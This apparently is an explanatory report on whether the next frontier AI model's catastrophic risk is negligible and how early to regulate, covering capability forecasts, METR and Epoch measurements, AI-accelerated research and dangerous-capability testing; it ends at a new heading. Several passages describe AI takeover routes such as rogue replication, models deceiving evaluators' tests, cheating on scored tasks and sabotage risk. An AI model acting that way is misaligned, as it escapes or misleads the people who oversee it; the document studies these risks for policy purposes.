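# Is the catastrophic risk from the next generation of frontier AI models negligible, and how early should it be regulated?

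## The argument that the next model is safe, and the two replies to it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, such as the best models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, have thought that the next frontier model would almost certainly not cause enormous harm. Some of them conclude that regulation can wait. Others want lawmakers to start at once anyway, because making laws takes years rather than the months needed to make a new model.

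### How models gain capability, and when they can do harm

A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Increasing compute, training data and the number of parameters together is called scaling. As a developer scales a model, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and useful abilities such as writing code or answering legal questions tend to improve. Capability also grows in other ways. Researchers find training methods that need less compute for the same result, and since September 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

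The curve predicts the error far better than it predicts any particular ability. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave a low-stakes example in the April 2023 episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. Hindsight bias is the habit of calling a good bet a mistake because it lost. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed more of this bias than the older GPT-3, but GPT-4 then scored about 100% on problems that test whether a model avoids it. A dangerous ability could appear just as abruptly.

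Harm can come at three points in a model's life. While a company trains and tests a model, the model might get out of its test environment, or someone might steal it. The company then uses the model internally, often for AI research. Labenz's guest, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He said the most obvious threshold to fear comes at this stage, when models become better than human researchers at developing AI and the most capable systems on the planet appear without human help. After release, anyone with an account can try to misuse the model.

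Months can separate these points. Labenz first used GPT-4 about half a year before the interview, when OpenAI had finished the main training run but not the safety work. The public got the model only in March 2023. More recently, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. A rule that applies only from release day does not cover training or internal use.

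### What "the next generation" and "risk" can mean

Tallinn defined a generation as a tenfold increase in training compute, and in 2023 he said these increases come 6 to 18 months apart. Other people use the word for the next named release, such as a new version of Claude. Still others use it for whatever anyone builds over the next six months, released or not. This last definition is probably the most useful for a lawmaker deciding whether to act this year.

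These steps differ greatly in size. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts a model's median stay at the top of that index at about seven weeks. At those rates, a new leader adds about 2 points on average, and a six-month window adds 7. Two points is roughly the smallest difference the index can detect. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and the next record-setting reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, with overlapping margins of error. But when Epoch AI compared the long steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it found dramatic gains both times on the tests that mattered at the time.

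So the same view of the danger gives different answers depending on whether the question covers one release, six months or a year. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier development carries a 1% chance of disaster per year, spread evenly. A six-month window then carries about 0.5%, and if about seven models take the lead during the year, each carries about 0.14%. Someone can truthfully call the next release very safe even though the risk over the whole year is about seven times higher.

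Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk includes much smaller events. Several laws and company safety frameworks set the threshold near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or one billion dollars of damage. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an event with 50 deaths. People who call the next model's risk trivial usually have extinction in mind, while most of the laws concern the lower threshold. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, an essay against slowing down, is typical. It argues that a fairly smart human has no idea how to end humanity and that an AI without outside help would also find it hard. That may well be right, but it has little bearing on whether a model could help a criminal group do a billion dollars of damage.

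### The argument, and where each reply attacks it

Written out, the case for waiting runs as follows.

1. Current frontier models are not catastrophically dangerous.
2. The next model will be a modest and predictable step beyond them.
3. The dangerous level of capability lies well beyond that step.
4. So the risk from the next model is trivial.
5. So regulation can wait.

Evidence for the first premise goes out of date quickly. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* rests much of its case on agency, the ability of an AI system to act by itself, and dismisses every AI agent of the time as a toy or a scam. In July 2026 Epoch AI described MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild real programs from scratch and may work alone for weeks; the best model scored 56%. Epoch also counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly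 record from before Claude Mythos Preview, and took the jump as a sign that AI finds such flaws at scale. Those disclosures came from defenders, and in another Epoch test, where models play a complex board game repeatedly, they showed little sign of learning from experience, but nobody can now defend the first premise on the ground that agents do not work.

A survey supports Premise 3. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But a model without general intelligence can still help someone write an effective cyberattack, so the survey is stronger evidence against the risk of extinction than against the risk of an event that kills fifty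 people.

Even if all three premises are true, step 4 follows only if the gap between current models and the dangerous level is larger than the next model's gain in capability, by more than the error in measuring both.

One reply is to deny step 4. A risk is negligible if it is small enough to leave out of a decision, and that depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. Tallinn's own estimate in The Cognitive Revolution was far higher, a 1% to 50% chance of a life-ending disaster for each tenfold increase in compute, with 7% as the middle value. He added that after five or six more such increases humanity would be "more likely dead than not". At his middle value, six steps carry a lower but still large risk of extinction, about 35%, and even odds would need roughly 11% per step. Labenz then asked whether the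 world had just survived such a gamble with GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but held that a figure under 1% would have been unreasonable beforehand. The estimate rests on one man's judgement, and a range of 1% to 50% is so wide that it mostly reflects his uncertainty.

*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, favours a global pause that would end only when it was clear how to go some way further with "negligible catastrophic risk", and would resume before the risk rose above that level. This reverses the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show that the next step is safe, and a lack of proof that it is dangerous would do little to justify taking it.

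The other reply grants step 4 and denies step 5. "The next model is safe" implies "regulation can wait" only if lawmakers can finish a rule between the first clear sign of danger and the arrival of a dangerous model, a premise the argument leaves out. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in 2023, objected that treaties and laws take years to make. Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the leading model will change about fifteen times in that period. People can also make the same argument before every release, and it will be correct every time until the dangerous model comes. Anyone who waited for the argument to fail before starting to draft will then have no rule ready.

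### The open letter and the 2023 debate

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

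The letter has 31,810 signatures. A Future of Life Institute newsletter listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari first among the signatories. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

The signatories claimed that nobody, including the makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" systems like GPT-4's successor, which contradicts premise 2. They did not claim that the successor would cause a catastrophe. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable, and to require more confidence where the possible effects were larger.

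The first long argument among people who already feared AI took place that September. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good, announced it on 8 September (EA Forum, *AI Pause Debate*, 2023). The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, sorted the contributions into five positions. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed even about what a pause was.

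The letter asked for a *simple pause*, in which labs stop now for six months or somewhat longer. Alexander found that nobody in the debate would argue for this, although many participants had signed the letter. He interpreted the letter as a compromise among people who each wanted something else. Most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause would not have stopped anything.

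Advocates of a *surgical pause* would let development continue and stop it just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last slightly less than the lead over less careful rivals, so if the West is two years ahead of China, it could pause for almost two years. The leading lab could even do this alone. This position comes closest to the argument for waiting, since it lets companies build the next model. An obvious weakness, which Alexander pointed out, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close. Proposals for a conditional pause, in which a test result triggers the stop, are meant to address this.

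A *regulatory pause* lasts until a competent regulator exists. Manheim proposed an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small models and routine uses of existing models with little review, and would check frontier models for abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves. Of the positions discussed, this one addresses slow lawmaking most directly, because it stops the models while lawmakers write the rules.

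People who want a *total stop* expect advanced models to deceive the regulator's tests, or to be too dangerous to run even on the regulator's own machines. If they are right, no test can establish premise 1 for such a model. Alexander could imagine a stop delaying dangerous models by a few decades, until ordinary computers are powerful enough to train one.

Nora Belrose opposed a pause in AI development. She thought that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, was going fairly well, and that a pause would move development towards less careful labs and countries.

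Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% and was willing to consider a regulatory or a surgical pause. He quotes Manheim, who concluded that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and only slightly about values. If so, better evidence about models and lawmaking should narrow it.

### From a year to seven weeks

In September 2023, "the next generation" meant whatever models would overtake GPT-4. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and The Decoder reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times up to the summer of 2026. These frequent changes partly reflect close competition, since models a point or two apart will often swap places even when progress is slow. The index's rate of increase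 is better evidence of how fast models are improving, and Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

The shorter leads matter most for the surgical pause. A lab whose best model stays ahead for seven weeks has perhaps seven weeks to spend on a unilateral stop, where Alexander's example had two years. (A company can replace its own leader, so its lead may outlast its model's, and the gap between countries is a separate matter.)

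*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* reports that calls for a pause grew again after widely reported alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it favors slower progress over a halt. A newer open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also refers to pace. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth's explanation that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car. Zvi says most of the signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and object only to far faster progress.

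## Forecasting what the next generation will be able to do

The case for waiting to regulate depends on a forecast that the next model will be a modest and predictable step beyond the current one. Forecasters usually measure some property of past models, fit a trend and extend it. The reliability of the forecast depends mostly on which property they measured.

### Training loss and useful abilities

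A scaling law is a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one at DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers the loss to about 1.86, a fall of 4%.

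That figure helps a company plan a training run, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.86 whether a model can break into a bank. If a task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. Anyone who tested only the whole task would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

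The formula also covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out the software around the model and the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage, in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards success. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters rather than to scaling. If he is right, a forecast based on compute alone would have missed that part of the advance. Most forecasters now extrapolate abilities directly.

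### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

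P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

How steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer matters more than the headline figures suggest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from METR's data file, lists the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time as 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.4 hours for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80% success the order reverses, with 70 minutes for Opus and 90 for Gemini, though the margins of error overlap. Marcus objects that a 50% threshold shows nothing about reliability, which is a fair objection for office work but may matter less to an attacker who can try ten times. Even so, repeated attempts help less than one might expect. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon,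 METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

METR's time horizons compare a model with a capable newcomer who lacks context, on tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in 12 hours. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. That seems too strong for comparisons between models. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the trend line would move up or down but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors concentrated in the long tasks would bend the line, however, and METR has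 measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

METR (2026) published its current doubling times in January, after enlarging its test from 170 to 228 tasks. The time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. It has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year, depending on the starting date. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set. The new set lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth faster even though the models themselves had not changed.

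METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and had added no other models by early October. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives that model's June result as either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. On 20 November, METR's research page listed a new report whose title describes models' abilities in AI research as rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

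### A broad index and a narrow series

The Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 14 points a year and is less sensitive to any one odd benchmark. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 in three of the four measures it tested, including the index and METR's horizon. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, but several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

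The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks one dangerous skill, hacking. Its tasks are more relevant for judging the risk of cyberattacks than an average that includes mathematics and general knowledge. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) also puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, between METR's own figures of 89 and 196 days. Anthropic also gives a figure of roughly four months.

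### Six months ahead of a 12-hour model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The projection from its 12 hours is 12 × 2^(days ahead / doubling time in days). At the fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, the projection for six months ahead is 12 × 2^(183/89), or about 50 hours.

| Doubling time | 2 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
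| 89 days | 19 hours | 50 hours | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 4 months | 17 hours | 34 hours | 96 hours | 770 hours |
| 196 days | 15 hours | 23 hours | 44 hours | 160 hours |

At six months, the project length forecast under the fastest assumption is only about twice that under the slowest. At two years, it is 22 times as long, at nearly two working years compared with about a month.

In the short run, uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the growth rate. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Combining the 5-hour estimate with the slowest growth rate gives a forecast of under 10 hours six months later, which is below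 METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 itself. Combining the 66-hour estimate with the fastest growth rate gives about 275 hours.

An error in measuring current ability matters less when forecasting the date models will reach a given level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that a tenfold measurement error would shift that date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings, and each doubling then took seven months. At 89 days per doubling, the same error shifts the date by about ten months.

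Claude Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6. Metavert lists it at 17.4 hours, which almost exactly matches the table's four-month row, but this is weak confirmation because the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes all three rows. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out between the two, scored 5.7 hours. The next release can easily be worse at these tasks than the best existing model, which is another reason to forecast capabilities for a period rather than for a particular product.

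### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the broad average have done well. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, close to its trend of 14. METR had a success of its own with a small step. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend, low-risk improvement. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that post.)

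GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On METR's revised figures, its time horizon was 214 minutes, roughly sixty times GPT-4's. But OpenAI had already achieved most of that gain in the models it released between the two, and people compared GPT-5 with the latest of these, o3, which had come out less than four months earlier and had a horizon of 121 minutes.

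Predicting one measure from another has been less accurate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used the correlation between index scores and horizons to predict that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and about 6 hours at 80%. METR's central estimates for the early version were roughly half his predictions, though both predictions fall within METR's wide intervals.

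Some skills have improved much more abruptly than the average. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% at the launch in March. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Forecasters in March had no trend to extend because all the scores were near zero. They did have a trend for hacking, but the UK Institute's results in the spring of 2026 still exceeded it.

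An average over many tests can rise smoothly even when a model goes from useless to good at one of them within two releases, because scores on the others hardly change in those months. A catastrophe needs only one or two abilities, perhaps finding software flaws or planning a laboratory procedure. The index's steady rise is therefore weak evidence that the next model will gain no dangerous skill, even though it is good evidence that the model will be only somewhat better overall, and this weakens the argument for waiting.

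Experts' forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But benchmark results can overstate what models can do. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

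Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the fullest case that forecasters have guessed too high. It uses OpenAI's data on how long a real research task its agents can complete inside the company with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart would imply, and it fell behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the same detail. Still, real work is closer to what matters than a puzzle score. His figures are more useful for judging how soon AI could run a research project than for judging its progress in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

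### Models that speed up their successors

Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. The main reason to doubt this is that AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. If AI doubles the speed of progress, a four-month doubling time becomes two months, and the forecast for six months after the 12-hour model in the table rises from 34 hours to 96.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Todd extrapolated the trend and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. In February, before those figures existed, Thomas Kwa of METR had used a simple eight-parameter model and got 99% automation around 2032.

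AI can do more of the work without producing results faster. Anthropic earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic later estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5.

METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026. It saw unreleased models' scores and data on training compute, and held about 15 interviews with staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95%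 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Zvi concedes that with only public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October, so an outsider who extrapolates from the latest release may be forecasting a model that already exists.

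The twofold figure is still uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact effect of AI was hard to state. METR itself cautions that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the gains may not extend to messy work. Todd had made a similar point about Mythos, suggesting that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and might simply have caught up. The frontier as a whole, from GPT-5 to Astra, shows nothing close to a doubling.

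In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had reason to treat this as very weak evidence, because in its 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The tools have improved enormously since then, but a company still does not speed up as much as its individual employees do, because experiments take time and compute.

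In July 2026, METR tested agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that they improved an already optimised run by only 1% to 1.5%. This is evidence against the idea that models can already do AI research without people. It matters less for METR's November finding, because staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous work. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much research might speed up before full automation.

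Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on the returns to research. If one doubling of AI ability speeds up research enough to produce half a further doubling, which produces a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two doublings. If each doubling leads to 1.2 more, the gains keep growing until something else runs out, such as chips or data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of whether these feedback effects could be strong enough to keep the gains growing. METR's investigators found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said their view had changed several times and that they were not confident in it.

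The trend could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, links the recent fast growth to companies expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, companies can no longer expand it faster than the budget grows, so the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

If every leading company sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the Epoch index would gain about 14 points over the next six months instead of 7. That is most of the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

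## Testing whether a model is below the dangerous level

The case for waiting to regulate starts from the premise that current models are not catastrophically dangerous. To defend it, developers and outside evaluators usually describe a way a model could cause a catastrophe, list the abilities it would need, and test for each with dangerous-capability evaluations. They then conclude that at least one ability is missing. One missing ability is enough to rule out that route to catastrophe, provided the list is right and nothing else, such as a skilled accomplice, can supply it.

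### One missing ability

In November 2025 METR published a full argument of this kind about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered the risk of an AI takeover and looked for two abilities that would make one much more plausible. These were speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold and rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without people and stops anyone from taking them away. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low if a model can do neither, though it accepts that there may be other routes to takeover.

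METR did not assess weapons, persuasion or any other misuse by people, so a criminal gang using the model to do a billion dollars of damage would not contradict its verdict. It also left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had covered for GPT-5, because it found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds to count.

The argument against a tenfold speed-up is partly arithmetic. If checking AI-written code takes researchers more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves, they cannot become ten times faster while checking everything, even if the AI writes instantly. To reach that speed, they would have to let agents work almost unsupervised, and the model's time horizon at 80% success, only about 30 minutes, was far too short for that. The argument also cites earlier agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but still made disastrous mistakes when stocking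 a vending machine.

### What a failed test shows

Showing that a model cannot do a task takes much more evidence than reporting that it was not seen to do it. METR set GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The final model and an early version together made five attempts at each project, and all failed. But a model that succeeds 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1%, METR would have needed about 300 failures in a row.

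Failures at easier tasks are better evidence. A model that often fails at three-hour tasks is unlikely to complete a month-long project, because the project contains many such tasks. This is why METR relies more on the time horizon than on the two long projects.

The weakest claim is "we cannot rule it out". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, has an example. Anthropic tested whether a variant of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't separate strong models from one another, and because the targets were simulated people. Those are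 good reasons to distrust the score, but they aren't evidence that the model is below the threshold.

### Leaving room for the next model

Because the next model may already be in training, the tested one has to fall short of the dangerous level by a safety margin, large enough that the next step cannot cross the threshold before anyone tests again. For time horizons, the condition is

H × g < T

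where H is the highest horizon consistent with the measurement, g is the factor by which horizons could grow before the next test, and T is the lowest horizon at which the threat becomes realistic.

After testing GPT-5, METR judged "incremental development" to be low-risk. It defined this as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. METR later acknowledged that the definition was circular. The judgment is little help to someone who doesn't know whether the next improvement will be that small.

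In November METR switched to a fixed period of six months. It resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It moved the starting date back 60 days, in case OpenAI had an equally capable model internally before release, and projected each trend forward. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other reasonable methods would give estimates below 20 hours, and that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be below the dangerous level for both threats. It concluded that the takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over those six months was "very low" if trends held.

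The bound held for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded it at about the date of the worst case, with a central estimate of 17.4 hours. The comparison is rough because METR's forecast did not cover Anthropic and METR had changed its task set in January, but Anthropic's ordinary result was still close to the worst case for OpenAI.

The projection depends heavily on the growth rate. On the old task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. At that rate, the top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, would grow to about 27 hours after six months plus the 60 days. This combines two pessimistic assumptions, but it exceeds METR's 20-hour limit.

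T is the least certain of the three quantities. METR argued from experience with earlier agents that 20 hours was too low to be dangerous, but nobody has measured the horizon of a dangerous model. Evaluators can rely less on a single number by also testing easier versions of the feared ability. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute sorts hacking tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. The institute also tests precursor skills separately from simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. If a model starts to pass the easier tasks, evaluators have some warning before it passes the hard ones.

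METR also had to rely on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that it introduced for GPT-5, and METR used one again in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence against METR's main results. METR had two weeks for the evaluation. On 12 November, OpenAI reported a bug that might have affected the results, and two days later METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report for review.

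### Anthropic's verdicts, from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published assessments of its models' sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In a pilot report on the summer of 2025, it rated this risk for Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic therefore twice declined to call the risk negligible, the word used by people who argue for waiting to regulate.

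The pilot verdict rested on the model's observed behaviour and Anthropic's safeguards, as well as on abilities the model lacked. METR (2025) notes in an external review that Anthropic also argued the verdict would apply to future models within a stated scope. Similarly, the sabotage argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, then turns to tests of the model's behaviour. A mixed argument like this can still hold if a model gains a new ability, but each part needs its own evidence.

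METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and agreed with its overall verdict, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available before a release and provides little evidence about a more capable successor.

Anthropic assessed some later models by comparing them with earlier ones. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview and that the catastrophic risk from releasing Opus 4.8 remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares that model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted in Zvi, *Claude Opus 5*). This method saves work and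 is sound as long as the earlier verdict was right, but any mistake in that verdict carries over to the assessment of every later model.

On 1 September, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It said that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its tests had not found the new model's behaviour much worse in most respects, and on an automated audit Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic raised the rating mainly because it had learned that its earlier picture was incomplete, so it was probably too confident when it rated the risk "very low" in July.

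Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to making new ones. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has passed CB-1 but not CB-2. For known weapons, Anthropic can therefore no longer say that the model is unable to help. Safety depends instead on the filters in the public version, the vetting of people who get the less restricted one, and the difficulty of getting the other things an attacker would need.

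### Novices in a biology laboratory

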